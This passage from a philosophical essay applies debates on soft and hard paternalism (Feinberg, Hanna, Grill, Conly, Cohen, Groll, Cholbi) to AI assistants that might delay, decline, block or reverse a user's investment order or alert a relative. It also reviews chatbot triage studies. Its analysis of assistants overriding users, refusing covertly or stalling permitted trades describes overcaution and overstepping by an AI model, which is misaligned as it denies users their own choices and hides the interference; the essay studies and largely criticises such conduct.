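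Poor choosers also tend to be worse off already. Suppose a ban on a risky kind of loan would lower a good chooser's well-being by 5 units, because she would have used the loan wisely, and raise a poor chooser's by 4. The ban lowers the total by 1. But if benefits to the worse-off person count double, his gain counts as 8 against her loss of 5, and the ban is worth having. Arneson says that, "to put the point aggressively", antipaternalism looks like an ideology of the good choosers.

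He admits that this argument concerns only welfare, which many people think is only part of morality. A believer in personal sovereignty would answer that poor choosers have the same right to run their lives as anyone else. The argument also overlooks people like Feinberg's mystic, who wants unusual things but does not choose badly, and who would be worse off under rules designed for the majority.

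Still, this view is a serious one for assistants, because a user without a financial adviser or a cautious friend may have only the assistant to stop them. Unlike a law, an assistant could protect the users who want protection and leave the others alone. But the people who make the worst choices may be the least likely to switch the protection on. A developer could reduce this problem by having it on by default and letting users switch it off.

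### Hanna: a person's interests always count

Hanna (2018), in *Hard and Soft Paternalism*, argues that the distinction between the two is "surprisingly difficult to draw in a satisfying way", although most antipaternalists depend on it. His book *In Our Best Interest*, from the same year, defends paternalism directly. According to Cohen, in a review of *In Our Best Interest*, Hanna makes two claims:

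1. It is always a valid reason in favour of intervening that doing so would advance some of the person's interests.
2. Intervening is permissible when it serves the person's best interest, all things considered, and wrongs nobody else.

Hanna leaves out some interests, such as a sadist's interest in cruelty, which may not count in favour of anything.

One can accept the first claim without the second, because a valid reason can be outweighed by a stronger one. The second claim implies that no one can wrong a person by doing what is best for her. Even so, its test is hard to meet. To justify blocking the investor's order, an assistant would have to be right that the block was best for her overall, counting her lost chance of wealth, her anger, and her reluctance to trust the assistant again.

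Hanna thinks many complaints about paternalism are complaints about doing it badly. If American drug laws systematically disadvantage people of colour, that is an argument against discriminatory drug laws, not against protecting people from drugs. Hanna also rejects the charge that paternalism insults people by implying that they cannot manage their own lives, since a paternalist need only doubt that people will reliably act prudently. Professors who require adult students to hand in drafts have the same doubt, and few people object to them. Laws against injustice also allow for the possibility that people will behave unjustly, and we do not usually take them as an insult.

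### Travellers who are to blame for not knowing

Most antipaternalists make an exception for ignorance, which is why they allow an onlooker to seize Mill's traveller. Hanna tests the exception on people who are responsible for their own ignorance. He argues that, by their own standards, antipaternalists will permit either too little intervention or too much. Two variants of the bridge case illustrate the problem.

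In one case, a man looking at his phone walks towards the bridge, past a large sign warning that it will collapse, without reading the sign. His ignorance is his own fault. If being at fault makes his choice as well protected as an informed one, an onlooker who could stop him must let him fall. Hardly any soft paternalist would accept this. Feinberg thought death too harsh a punishment for stubbornness, and it seems at least as harsh a punishment for inattention.

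In the other case, a woman crosses an old footbridge every morning. An engineer who has just inspected it offers to tell her how safe it is. She asks him not to, because she will go on using the bridge anyway and hearing a figure would spoil her walk. She too is responsible for her ignorance. If ignorance removes her protection from interference even then, the engineer may hold her by the arm until she listens. Soft paternalists would not want to permit that either, since she is a calm adult who considered the offer and declined it.

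The best reply is that what matters is whether the person has accepted the risk, not whether they are to blame. The woman knows she has not found something out and accepts the risk, like Feinberg's man who crosses the April ice without knowing how thin it is. The man with the phone has not accepted any risk, so the onlooker may stop him, but the engineer must leave the woman alone.

Hanna also argues that the most promising defences of the exception ignore the difference between voluntarily bringing something about and voluntarily taking a risk. A defender might say that the onlooker may stop the man with the phone because he is not falling into the river voluntarily. But that explanation would also allow the onlooker to stop an informed traveller who accepts a one-in-ten chance of falling. If that traveller is unlucky, he does not fall voluntarily either, because all he did voluntarily was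 take the risk.

A soft paternalist therefore has to rely on the claim that the man did not accept the risk, and has to say how much risk the woman on the footbridge accepted. She may have been willing to risk crossing an old bridge, but that hardly seems to cover a bridge that the engineer has found will give way under the next person to use it. He should tell her, and a soft paternalist can plausibly say that this danger goes beyond any she had in mind. But her protection then depends on the engineer's guess about what she had in mind.

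If a user scrolls past a risk notice without reading it, an assistant should make sure that he has seen it. Another user may ask the assistant to stop quoting failure rates because she has made up her mind. It should do as she asks unless it learns something she could not have meant to ignore, such as a bankruptcy ruling issued that morning.

Hanna concludes that ignorance makes no difference in itself. If others may stop an ignorant person, they may also stop an informed person in an otherwise similar case, provided that stopping him would do as much good. But a midwife who knowingly crosses a dangerous bridge probably has a good reason, so stopping her does less good than stopping a man who has not noticed the danger. In practice, Hanna's view would therefore still permit more interference with ignorant people than with informed ones. Hanna and Feinberg disagree about people who knowingly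 take a grave risk for very little, like a man who crosses to win five dollars.

### The motorcycle course

Feinberg would not let the state make motorcyclists wear helmets, but he would let it make them take a safety course first. After the course, each rider would know the dangers, and the decision about the helmet would be voluntary enough.

Cohen reports that Hanna finds this position unstable. If the state may send an unwilling rider to the course because it will do her good, it is already overriding her wishes for her own sake, and it is unclear why it may not also make her wear the helmet. If it may not override her wishes for her own sake, the course is hard paternalism too, because it takes away her freedom to decide how she makes her own choices. The course might even be the greater nuisance. If it lasts six hours and fastening a helmet takes ten seconds, she would have to fasten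 her helmet 2,160 times to spend as much time on it.

A soft paternalist can answer that the course, unlike the helmet law, eventually returns the decision to the rider. On this view, the course is a "temporary intervention", a phrase *Mill versus Paternalism* quotes from Feinberg, and it does for a new rider what being seized does for Mill's traveller. The soft paternalist is judging each measure by who makes the final decision rather than by how many hours it takes.

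This is a good answer for riders who do not know the dangers, but a poor one for a nurse who has treated a hundred injured motorcyclists, since the course could teach her nothing new. The state could let her take a ten-minute test instead. If testing riders separately were too expensive, it might still send everybody on the course, but the nurse would be giving up six hours for the sake of other riders. That might be unfair to her, though it would not be paternalism towards her. Feinberg makes a similar argument about walkers in the hunting season who know the danger and want to take the risk.

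A harder case is a rider who would fail the test but refuses the course because she would rather not know the details. A soft paternalist who lets the woman on the footbridge remain ignorant should let this rider do the same, as long as she understands that motorcycling is dangerous and that she is turning down information about it. The soft view therefore seems to support a short test, with the course required only for riders who fail it and have not knowingly declined to learn more. Hanna is right that making the course compulsory for everyone goes further than Feinberg's principle allows, but this does not show that the principle is unstable.

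An assistant could ask a new brokerage user one question, about what happens to shareholders when a company fails, and skip the lesson if she answers correctly.

### The jump at the threshold

Both this kind of check and Feinberg's test as a whole need a threshold. Grill argues that wherever soft paternalists set it, the case for interfering will change abruptly in strength when a choice crosses it.

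Grill's example is a woman who is about to kill herself. Suppose the reason to save her life has a strength of 10 and the reason to respect her liberty has a strength of 4. If her choice is not quite voluntary enough, both reasons count, and the case for stopping her is stronger by 6. If she then learns one more small fact that makes her choice just voluntary enough, her own good no longer counts as a reason for interfering. Only the reason to respect her liberty remains, so the case against stopping her is stronger by 4. A tiny change in her knowledge has turned a clearly right interference into a clearly wrong one. Feinberg requires a choice to be more voluntary when the harm is graver, but this only changes where the jump occurs and doesn't make it smaller.

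Grill accepts that people often have to draw somewhat arbitrary lines, as when a hiker decides whether a bridge is safe enough to cross. But only antipaternalism requires a line beyond which a person's welfare ceases to matter. Antipaternalists might say that this line is blurred, with a zone in which there is no fact about whether others may interfere. Grill does not think this helps, because interference would still be overwhelmingly justified on one side of the zone and overwhelmingly unjustified on the other.

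He offers antipaternalists a repair, which is to let a person's good count for less and less as her choice becomes more voluntary. In a simple version, let *v* run from 0 for a wholly involuntary choice to 1 for a perfectly voluntary one, and replace the fixed discount *d* in the earlier formula with 1 − *v*. With *g* again for the reason to save her and *l* for the reason to respect her liberty, others may stop her only if

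(1 − *v*) × *g* > *l*.

If *g* is 10 and *l* is 4, the answer changes when *v* is 0.6. The case for stopping her is stronger by 0.1 when *v* is 0.59 and weaker by 0.1 when *v* is 0.61. The two sides are almost equal near the point where the answer changes, as one would expect in a borderline case.

Under the repaired formula, if *g* were 100, others could stop a woman whose choice scored 0.95, because a twentieth of 100 is 5, which is more than 4. Since hardly anyone's choice is perfectly voluntary, soft paternalists who accepted this formula would have to let others override very careful choices when the loss was large enough. In such cases they would in effect be hard paternalists.

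Another of Grill's objections concerns young teenagers. Their liberty matters, yet nearly everyone thinks parents may weigh it against their safety. If that is right for a girl of thirteen, it is unclear why an adult's safety should have no weight at all. The most likely answer is that adults choose better and have more to lose from interference, but that is a reason to give an adult's liberty more weight rather than to ignore her safety.

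Grill also compares a carefully planned suicide for philosophical reasons with a game of Russian roulette among five people. The suicide is five times as likely to kill, so Feinberg would set a much lower standard of voluntariness for the roulette players than for the philosopher. Grill finds this absurd. He thinks others should consider how valuable the liberty is, and that the freedom to play a deadly party game is not worth much. Feinberg would refuse to compare liberties this way, because it lets outsiders decide which of a person's purposes are important. But the example shows that a high degree of voluntariness can protect a choice that matters very little to anyone's freedom.

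### Conly on poor reasoning

Conly (2013) rejects the threshold in *Against Autonomy*, arguing that no natural line separates informed people from ignorant ones because most of us only "sort of know" the risks we run. Her only test is whether the benefits of interfering outweigh the drawbacks, including the psychological burden on the people affected.

Her main evidence comes from psychology and behavioural economics, which she takes to show that people regularly make mistakes that defeat their own goals. Warnings and higher prices do not help enough. When she wrote, about 20 percent of American adults still smoked, and she thinks most of them probably wished they didn't. She would ban cigarettes and trans fats, make restaurants serve smaller portions, require people to save more, and limit how much debt they can take on.

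Conly starts with a man about to drink anti-freeze because he thinks it is a sports drink. She would grab his arm even if he had heard her warning and refused to believe it. Feinberg would agree, since he would hold back the man who calls the warning about the bridge a lie. But Conly thinks that many other situations are essentially the same, and this is harder to accept, because a smoker, unlike the man with the anti-freeze, may have the facts right and think the pleasure worth the danger.

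Conly would reply that most smokers do not think so on reflection, and that she wants to help people achieve their own goals. In Dworkin's terms she is a weak paternalist, because she would correct people's means and not their ends, although she would use force to do it. Her argument therefore gives little reason to override the investor who prefers a small chance of great wealth. Evidence that people in general reason badly about money does not show that this investor has done so. Unlike a legislator, an assistant does not have to rely on averages, because it can ask her.

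Conly also wants elected governments to do the interfering. She thinks it would be chaotic and inefficient for individuals to correct one another. She also does not think that widespread irrationality entitles one group to rule the rest, since everyone shares it. That includes developers, so her book gives little support to a company that wants its assistant to overrule users on the company's own judgment.

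One can doubt Feinberg without going as far as Conly. In *Liberalism and Paternalism*, Shafer-Landau is uneasy about his doubts, partly because he has strong liberal instincts that he would like to justify. Many people are probably in a similar position. They would stop Tom but vote against a ban on cigarettes.

### Cohen's reply to Hanna

Cohen thinks Hanna's argument succeeds if all that matters is whether people end up doing what they have most reason to do. But a reasonable alternative is that people have their own lives to lead, and others may treat them only in ways they can reasonably accept.

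Cohen imagines a woman who, like Glod, prefers to be free to fail. She believes that when others decide what they may do to her, they should give no weight to a gain in her welfare that she hasn't agreed to. Some smokers may similarly prefer a world in which they can smoke and suffer for it to one in which nobody lets them smoke. Cohen doesn't find this attitude unreasonable. If it is reasonable, interfering with the woman for her own good treats her in a way that she can reasonably reject.

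Hanna could count a person's wish to run her own life among her interests and give it great weight. This would protect her most of the time, but it would not meet her demand that others not weigh her welfare against her wishes at all. Parry's account of control over one's own good supports that demand.

Cohen accepts that this reasoning has awkward consequences, since concern for people's own good could no longer help to justify prescription laws or compulsory saving for retirement. Cohen suggests that many liberals who call themselves soft paternalists may not be antipaternalist enough. Mill's traveller is less of a problem, because Cohen thinks stopping him might differ in kind from policies such as limiting the size of soft drinks.

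The main difficulty is that other people can demand the opposite. Someone who knows he chooses badly might reasonably reject a rule that forbids everyone to protect him from his own decisions. A law usually has to disappoint one of these people, but an assistant can ask each user which treatment they prefer. If the investor has said she does not want protection from her own decisions, Cohen's argument applies to her in full. If she has never considered the question, she has not refused protection, and the assistant would do better to ask her than to assume she agrees with either Hanna or Cohen.

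## Which steps beyond a warning count as interference

Mill's traveller can cross the bridge without help, so anyone who wants to stop him has to physically restrain him. But the assistant can stop the investor's plan by doing nothing, because she needs it to place her order, and it is not obvious that doing nothing counts as interference.

Suppose a taxi driver refuses to take the traveller to the bridge. The driver has withheld only his own car and labour, and the traveller can hail another taxi. But if the traveller's own car would not start whenever he set out for the bridge, he would complain that somebody had tampered with it. An assistant's refusal can resemble either case. An investor who can also place orders on her phone loses only the assistant's help when it refuses, but if her broker accepts orders only through the assistant, a refusal cuts her off from her own money.

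### Fatima's keys and Rob's keys

Groll (2018), in *Paternalism and Rights*, draws a similar contrast with two sets of car keys. Fatima loves loud concerts and has ignored her doctors' warning that she may lose all her hearing within a year unless she wears earplugs. She wants to go to a concert tonight. In one version, her friend Rob hides her car keys to protect her hearing. In the other, she can get there only in Rob's car, which he knows she will take with or without his permission, so he hides his own keys.

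Hiding Fatima's keys is plainly interference, since the keys and the car are hers. Philosophers disagree about Rob's keys.

On a liberty-based account, an act is paternalistic only if it limits what a person is free to do. Fatima was never entitled to use Rob's car, and without it she is as free as she would be if he had never bought one. Groll expects Feinberg would have seen no interference here, and so no paternalism. Dworkin's case of the hidden sleeping pills raises the same doubt if the pills belong to the spouse who hides them. His entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds the case of a father who doubts that one of his children can manage money, and so leaves that child's share to another child with instructions to spend it in the first child's interests. The first child had no legal claim to the money, so it is hard to identify a liberty the child has lost. By this standard,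 an assistant that declines a request is usually not acting paternalistically.

A judgment-based account defines paternalism by why someone steps in. Begon describes this approach as an alternative for writers who doubt that they can define paternalism by what it restricts. In the philosopher Seana Shiffrin's definition, which Groll quotes, one person treats another paternalistically when she substitutes her judgment for the other's, on matters that are rightly the other's to control, because she thinks hers is better. She can do this by an act or an omission, and Shiffrin allows that she may stay entirely within her rights. Rob's refusal to give Fatima his keys fits this definition because he believes that she decides badly about her own ears.

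Cholbi (2016), in *Paternalism and our Rational Powers*, explains why an omission can count as paternalistic interference. A paternalist considers what the other person will do if she acts and if she doesn't, then picks whichever leads to the result she thinks best. It makes no moral difference which she picks, since either way she is trying to steer someone whose judgment she trusts less than her own. Persuasion and consent usually don't count, because persuasion appeals to the other person's judgment and consent expresses it.

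Groll reaches a similar verdict about Rob for a different reason. He argues that competent people have a right to be the only ones who act solely or overridingly for their own good, unless they authorize somebody else. Rob violates that right whichever keys he hides. Groll no longer thinks that paternalism is wrong because it is insulting. He says the right doesn't forbid surprise parties, because hosts normally presume that the guest would approve. Partners give each other some leeway to look after one another, and students give a professor some authority to require drafts for their benefit. Similarly, someone who signs up for a savings coach has authorized it to resist her spending, while someone who signs up for a tool that places trades has authorized much less.

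Any account based on motive has the awkward consequence that a caring refusal can be wrong where a self-interested one is not. On such an account, Rob wrongs Fatima if he keeps his car from her to save her hearing, but not if he just wants to go for a drive. Likewise, a developer whose assistant declines risky trades for fear of lawsuits would not wrong its users, but a competitor whose assistant declines them out of concern for users would. Groll accepts that motive can make this kind of difference. He notes that if Rob mainly wanted no part in Fatima's harming herself, his refusal might not be straightforwardly paternalistic.

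The judgment-based account still seems right to count some refusals as paternalism. Otherwise a developer could steer its users' lives by withholding help and never have to justify it. But we can't tell from a bad reason how serious the interference is. Groll says only that the right he describes gives a reason against stepping in, which other reasons may outweigh. To judge an assistant's conduct, we also need to know what the user loses, whether she can get it elsewhere, and whether the assistant tells her what it is doing.

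### Asking for confirmation

Answering a request for confirmation takes the investor a few seconds. She can go ahead by saying yes, so she doesn't need to go elsewhere, and the assistant cannot ask her without her knowing. On a liberty-based account this hardly counts as interference, although Begon quotes Feinberg, who insists that there is no such thing as a "trivial interference" with personal sovereignty.

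On a judgment-based account, the purpose of a question matters. If the investor types 100,000 shares where she has always bought 100, the assistant may ask whether she added three zeros by accident. Nearly everyone would welcome that question, so the assistant can presume her consent. A question meant to make her reconsider expresses some doubt about her judgment, but it still leaves the decision to her. Cholbi treats a willingness to see whether reasons will move someone as evidence that one is not being paternalistic.

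He adds, following the philosopher George Tsai, that people can offer reasons in a way that still shows distrust, for example by overwhelming someone with arguments while pressing her to decide quickly. An assistant would do this if it answered the investor with five screens of statistics and a countdown clock. It would also show distrust if it asked whether she was sure and, after she said yes, asked again in different words. If no answer will satisfy the assistant, it is refusing her request without saying so.

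Many users may be glad to agree in advance to be asked for confirmation. In *From Whether to How Much*, Mihale-Wilson (2025) asked 272 people how much of a task they would hand over to an AI agent in 23 everyday situations. They most often chose to delegate part of it. That fits an arrangement in which the assistant prepares an order and the user approves it. But people who want a say in how an assistant carries out a task haven't necessarily asked it to question their goals.

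### Delay

A night's delay can cost money. Suppose the investor orders $200,000 of shares at $10 each, the assistant holds the order until morning, and the price opens at $10.50. She can now afford only 19,047 shares rather than 20,000. Had the price fallen, she would have gained. Either way, she could not buy when she wanted to, so a delay limits her liberty for as long as it lasts.

How easily she can avoid the delay depends on whether she knows about it. If the assistant says it will hold the order until nine o'clock, she can place the order herself. If it says only that the order is "processing", she will probably wait, and the delay will in effect block the order for the whole night.

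The figures from Grossmann's box-opening experiment show how people use a delay when they have the power to impose one. With $20 in each of the 25 boxes and one box that wipes out everything, opening *k* boxes pays, on average,

$20 × *k* × (25 − *k*) / 25,

which is highest, at $124.80, for 12 or 13 boxes. In November 2023, 2,702 American adults each set a cap on the number of boxes that a stranger could open. Grossmann assigned them at random to four groups, which differed in when the stranger would decide.

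| When the stranger decides | Respondents | Average cap | Boxes they expected the average person to open |
|---|---|---|---|
| At once | 639 | 17.4 | 12.2 |
| After a day | 717 | 17.7 | 11.1 |
| At once, with the option to revise a day later | 656 | 17.3 | 10.9 |
| At once or after a day, as the respondent chooses | 690 | 17.7 | 11.6 |

Respondents expected a day's thought to make the average person more cautious by about one box, but they did not allow the stranger any more freedom as a result. The caps differed by no more than chance would produce, and Grossmann calculates that the data are about twelve times more likely if a compulsory day's wait does not affect the cap than if it does.

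Among respondents who could impose the delay, 38.7 percent did so and 64.5 percent capped the number of boxes. In the group whose stranger decided at once, 67.9 percent imposed a cap. The option to delay therefore left the use of caps almost unchanged, but it raised the share of respondents who imposed any restriction by about ten percentage points, to 78.0 percent.

Grossmann tentatively suggests that people see the two tools as suited to different mistakes. A wait may help someone slightly too bold, while a cap stops someone reckless. The size of the caps fits this explanation, since respondents thought on average that a person should open 9.6 boxes, but the average cap of 17.5 let the stranger go well past the most profitable number.

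The task was an unemotional arithmetic problem, and Grossmann warns that the result may not hold for decisions made in anger or distress. Respondents also gave up nothing by adding a restriction, and the wait burdened the stranger unusually little because the study took two days whatever anyone chose. Even so, most of the people who could impose the wait chose not to. A developer who wants to hold orders overnight therefore has to defend the delay as a restriction in its own right.

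The group whose stranger could revise the decision suggests a gentler design. Where a purchase is easy to cancel, as many hotel bookings are, an assistant can carry out the instruction at once and remind the user the next day that she can still back out, so she loses nothing. This would not work for the investor, because nobody will take the shares back at the price she paid.

### Declining

When an assistant declines, the user loses its help, which matters much more to some users than to others. An investor who knows her broker's website is delayed by a minute, while a blind investor who manages her account by voice may be unable to make the purchase at all. A purely judgment-based account would treat these cases alike, because both investors were refused for the same reason, so the liberty-based account is the better guide here. If an assistant is the only practical way for someone to reach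 her own money, its refusal is more like hiding Fatima's keys than hiding Rob's.

An assistant can interfere by doing nothing, most clearly when the user has handed something over. Suppose Fatima gives Rob her keys to hold while she changes, and he then refuses to give them back. Rob has only stood still, but he has taken her car away from her. An assistant entrusted with the investor's only password is in the same position, and if it declines to help, it should at least return the password.

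If she does have other ways to buy, an open refusal is among the milder forms of paternalism. Cholbi compares two friends who want him to be more frugal. One insists that he give her no birthday presents. The other disables the pop-up advertisements on his computer that feed his compulsive spending. He finds the first friend's conduct less objectionable, and an assistant that merely declines to take part in a purchase resembles the first friend.

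A hidden refusal is worse, and Cholbi's theory helps explain why. He divides practical reasoning into three powers: recognizing an end as worth considering, choosing among ends, and carrying out the choice. His example is a recovered alcoholic who wants her adult child never to drink. She could try to keep the child ignorant of alcohol by choosing dry restaurants and changing the channel during alcohol advertisements. She could exaggerate the dangers of drinking. Or, if the child has already decided not to drink, she could hide an invitation to a bar. Cholbi thinks keeping the child ignorant is the most serious wrong, because it affects all the child's later choices, and hiding the invitation is the least serious, because it serves a goal the child already has.

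An assistant has corresponding ways to stop the investor from buying. It could leave the company out of every search, so that she never thinks of buying it. It could overstate the chance of failure. Or it could tell her that it will not place the order. Unlike the other two, this lets her object, and it leaves her with her goal, an accurate picture of the risk, and a reason to look for another way to buy.

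### Telling a third party

If the assistant writes to the investor's brother, it seems to wrong her even before he does anything about it. She has lost control over who knows her business, and she cannot regain it by going to another assistant, because nobody can make her brother forget. On a liberty-based account, little is wrong until he acts, because she can still buy the shares. Shiffrin's definition fits the case better, since whom a person tells about her savings is plainly for her to control.

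OpenAI already alerts third parties in some circumstances. For adults, it alerts a trusted contact whom the user has named. According to OpenAI's *Trusted contacts in ChatGPT*, ChatGPT tells the user that it may notify the contact before any human reviewer sees a flagged conversation. In the sample alert, OpenAI names the user, says that they discussed suicide in a way that may indicate a serious safety concern, and warns that the system may have misread the conversation. When it launched the feature in May, OpenAI said that it aimed to review flagged conversations in under an hour.

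Teenagers have a different arrangement. A parent and a teenager can link their accounts, and alerts to the parent are then on by default. OpenAI's *Managing parental controls in ChatGPT* lists three main triggers:

- reviewers find a serious risk of self-harm;
- reviewers find behaviour that may point to an eating disorder and could signal a health concern;
- OpenAI permanently closes the teenager's account over conversations about violence.

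OpenAI is also introducing alerts to parents when ChatGPT ends a conversation or suspends an account over violence. The parent never receives the conversation. The teenager can unlink the accounts at any time, but the parent learns of it. These alerts need less defence than alerts about adults would, because Mill did not apply his principle to children and Shiffrin would not call it paternalism to treat a child as a child.

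OpenAI has been more reluctant to involve the authorities. Its *Helping people when they need it most* (2025) said the company might refer imminent threats of serious physical harm to others to law enforcement, but was not referring self-harm cases, to respect users' privacy. *Introducing parental controls*, from the same year, described a possible exception for teenagers. The company was working out when to contact the police or other emergency services if it detected an imminent threat to life and could not reach a parent. *Our commitment to community safety* says, in a discussion of violence, that the company may contact others in some sensitive cases and refers cases to law enforcement when appropriate.

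For adults, this is close to Mill's line. The company may report a danger to other people without the user's agreement, but an alert about a danger to the user goes to someone the user has chosen. None of the triggers covers a reckless investment. If the investor had named her brother and asked the assistant to tell him about any trade above $50,000, a message to him would be a service to her. Without that request, it would betray her confidence, even if the developer meant well. She should also hear about the message before it is sent, so that she can tell her brother herself or explain why the alarm is false.

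### Blocking and reversing

If the assistant locks the investor's account, she cannot get around the lock by using her phone, because the phone opens the same account. Reversing a purchase goes further, because it takes away something she already owns. If she bought 20,000 shares at $10 and the assistant sold them a minute later at $9.95, it would have overruled her and cost her $1,000. Liberty-based and judgment-based accounts both count these steps as interference.

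Banks freeze cards after suspicious payments, and few customers object. The bank suspects that a thief is using the card, and the customer has good reason to want the thief stopped. The bank usually lifts the freeze once the customer confirms that she made the payment. This precedent would not justify an assistant in keeping the account locked after the investor had confirmed her order.

Cholbi's ranking does not support a developer who defends a block on the ground that it affects only the investor's power to carry out her choice. Concealing the invitation is a mild wrong because the child already wants to stay sober, whereas the investor wants the shares. Blocking her would be comparably mild only if she had resolved to give up such trades, as she did in January when she asked the assistant to stop her impulsive ones.

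*Future Selves, Paternalism, and Our Rational Powers*, forthcoming in *Inquiry*, casts doubt on Cholbi's ranking. It describes a Jehovah's Witness who refuses a blood transfusion that is not needed to save her life. Doctors could hypnotize her so that she has no thoughts about transfusions, or so that she cannot move while they give her the blood. Cholbi's ranking makes the first worse, because it interferes with her recognition of ends, while the second interferes only with her ability to act. The paper describes the paralysis as more repellent, but allows that others may find both equally bad. Cholbi can answer that the horror comes partly from the force, which is a separate wrong. Even so, the example suggests that openly blocking a person's action can be as serious as secretly manipulating her when she cares deeply about what she is trying to do.

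### One rule for millions of users

Rob acts on what he knows about Fatima, but a developer's rule applies to everyone who uses the assistant, including people who have thought hard about the risk. The philosopher Jonathan Quong regards this uniformity as a defect in paternalistic laws. He discusses an example in which a friend offers you $50 to visit a nature park so that you will learn to appreciate it, and the state subsidizes the park for the same purpose. Quong thinks the friend's offer is easier to justify because the friend knows you, whereas the state treats everyone as unable to appreciate nature without a bribe.

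Jonathan Turner (2024), in *Paternalism at a Distance*, argues that a uniform rule is more respectful than one based on a judgment about a particular person. Suppose a stranger puts free park tickets through random letterboxes, with a note saying that people in general neglect nature. You would think her eccentric. Now suppose the note says that she knows you, has noticed that you fail to appreciate nature, and would like you to reconsider. Most people would find this much more offensive, although it is based on better information. A seat belt law resembles the random tickets because legislators have made no judgment about any particular driver.

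If Turner is right, a developer should prefer rules that don't single anyone out. For example, an assistant might ask users to confirm any order that would put more than half of an account into one company. The investor could see this as she sees a speed bump, as something meant for everyone. She would have more reason to feel judged if the assistant questioned her because of what she had said about her divorce last week. The advantage disappears if a rule applies only to a group that people already look down on. If only users over seventy had a waiting period, each of them would see that the developer thinks poorly of old people.

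Soft paternalism conflicts with keeping this distance, because an assistant can apply Feinberg's test better the more closely it examines the investor's state of mind. Turner thinks that people should reveal themselves in this way only within a personal relationship of trust, and that the state cannot offer one. A company that stores its users' conversations can't easily offer one either, even if its assistant sounds like a friend. A reasonable compromise is to ask everyone who places a large order the same short question and use only the answer, so that the investor decides how much to reveal.

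Turner's argument is about states and does not fully apply to companies. He thinks a state may assess how rationally its citizens choose because it is responsible for their well-being. A developer has no such general responsibility, and its users did not elect it. However, users can leave a developer's service more easily than citizens can leave a state.

But a refusal to help restricts people more as more assistants adopt it. If one assistant declines to place the investor's order, she can turn to another. If all the leading assistants declined such orders, and brokers had closed their websites and telephone lines, she would be like Tony, whose friend bought up all the chocolate in town. Each developer would only have withheld its own help, but together they would have imposed a ban that no legislature had passed. So an account based on liberty may condemn the pattern even if it permits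 each refusal on its own, and a developer with most of the market has less right than a small one to call its refusals a private matter.

Small burdens also add up across many users. If ten million users each spend ten seconds on an unnecessary question, they lose more than three years in total. This is a reason for an assistant to ask only when the possible loss is large.

### Whether users notice

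A user can object to an interference, or switch to another assistant, only if she notices it. *Invisible Paternalism in Agentic IS* (Mihale-Wilson, 2025, International Conference on Information Systems) reports a field study of whether people recognize when an AI assistant oversteps. The 305 participants considered 23 everyday scenarios in which assistants took varying degrees of initiative. They broadly accepted soft paternalism, which here seems to mean help that leaves the user in control, and consistently resisted assistants that acted entirely on their own. Yet they did not always see those actions as reducing their autonomy.

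The combination is puzzling, since people usually resist such conduct because it takes control away from them. Perhaps some participants disliked being bypassed even when the assistant did what they would have chosen, as a judgment-based account would predict. Or they may have worried about mistakes. Either way, a developer cannot infer from users' silence that its assistant has left their choices alone, and general approval in a survey does not authorize an assistant to hold back a particular user's order. If the assistant does more than warn the investor, it has to tell her so at the time, clearly enough that she cannot mistake the intervention for a technical delay.

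## Whether an assistant can tell that a choice is not voluntary

Soft paternalists can apply their principle only if they can tell which choices are not voluntary enough. An assistant usually has only what the user types to judge by, while Feinberg's onlooker can see the skater's face and smell his breath, and Feinberg's tribunal can send for a psychiatrist.

Asking a question is often enough to reveal ignorance. If an investor thinks the government insures her shares, asking what she would lose if the company failed will probably expose the mistake. The assistant could also skip the question and tell everyone who places such an order that nobody insures the shares. A user who already knew would lose a few seconds. Asking her to describe the risk in her own words is a better test than asking "Do you understand?", since most people say yes to that.

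Impairment and coercion are harder to detect than ignorance. An investor may know what happens to shareholders when a company fails and still be drunk, or have a partner standing behind her telling her what to type. Stating a fact will not remove either problem. The assistant has to infer her condition from the text, often without her help.

### Suicidal intent, psychosis and delusion

The most detailed error rates concern psychiatric emergencies. *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (Weilnhammer, Luettgau and colleagues, 2026) used 112 fictional cases, including suicidality, psychosis, eating disorders and substance use. A language model wrote the cases and a psychiatrist checked them. Each chatbot read a message of about 560 words containing every relevant fact, and said whether the person needed routine care, an assessment within a week, one within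 24 to 48 hours, or one immediately.

The chatbots missed few emergencies, giving too low a rating in 23 of 415 emergency trials (5.5 percent, with a margin of error from about 2 to 16 percent). But they raised many false alarms. In the roughly 1,260 trials with less urgent cases, they overstated the urgency 763 times, or about three times in five, and never understated it. Their confidence ratings did not help separate good answers from bad ones, because they rated their confidence as high in 96 percent of trials, including all 23 missed emergencies. A developer therefore could not solve the problem by telling an assistant to step in only when it reports high confidence.

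Real conversations are harder, because users may leave out the fact that matters. Weilnhammer and colleagues point out that people who lack insight into their condition may want to discuss a grandiose plan or a supposed persecutor rather than their health. A manic investor might write three paragraphs about the company's brilliant future without mentioning that she has hardly slept for a week. In many of the missed emergencies, the chatbots had identified a severe decline but played it down because the person was not suicidal or violent, and the manic investor would not be either.

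Models do better at recognizing statements of suicidal thoughts. In *Conversational trajectory degrades large language model detection of suicidal ideation*, Kalinich, Luccarelli and colleagues (2026) inserted 400 statements, some suicidal and some not, into therapy transcripts and synthetic conversations, at points up to 200 turns in. They had 49 models and eight clinicians classify the statements, and scored both groups by F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of real cases caught with the share of flags that are correct. The clinicians averaged 0.86 at the start of a conversation and after 200 turns. Every family of models got worse as conversations grew longer, but eight of the nine proprietary models still beat the clinicians' average at 200 turns. Repeating the instructions restored most of what the top models had lost on therapy transcripts.

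A developer could reasonably trust a leading model to notice a suicidal statement about as well as a clinician would, but many users never make one. Li, Yang and colleagues (2025) note in *Can Large Language Models Identify Implicit Suicidal Ideation?* that people in private conversations often express suicidal thoughts in subtle or conflicted ways.

Delusions are even harder to recognize, partly because human readers disagree about them. *The Dynamics of Delusion* (2026) compared a language model's judgments of which chat messages endorsed a delusion with the majority view of three human raters. The model caught 80 percent of the delusional messages from users, but a third of the user messages it flagged were not delusional by the raters' standard. The raters themselves agreed only moderately, scoring 0.53 on a scale where 0 is chance-level agreement and 1 is perfect agreement.

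Sometimes no single message shows the problem. *It Is the Journey, Not the Destination* describes users who drift towards delusions or suicidal crises over days or weeks, and argues that they can deteriorate through lost sleep, compulsive use and withdrawal from other people without the chatbot writing anything overtly unsafe. Medical history may not help either. Dolan (2026), in *“AI psychosis” appears rare but real*, reports that 61 percent of such cases at one large medical centre involved people in their first episode of psychosis, who had no earlier episode to tell an assistant about.

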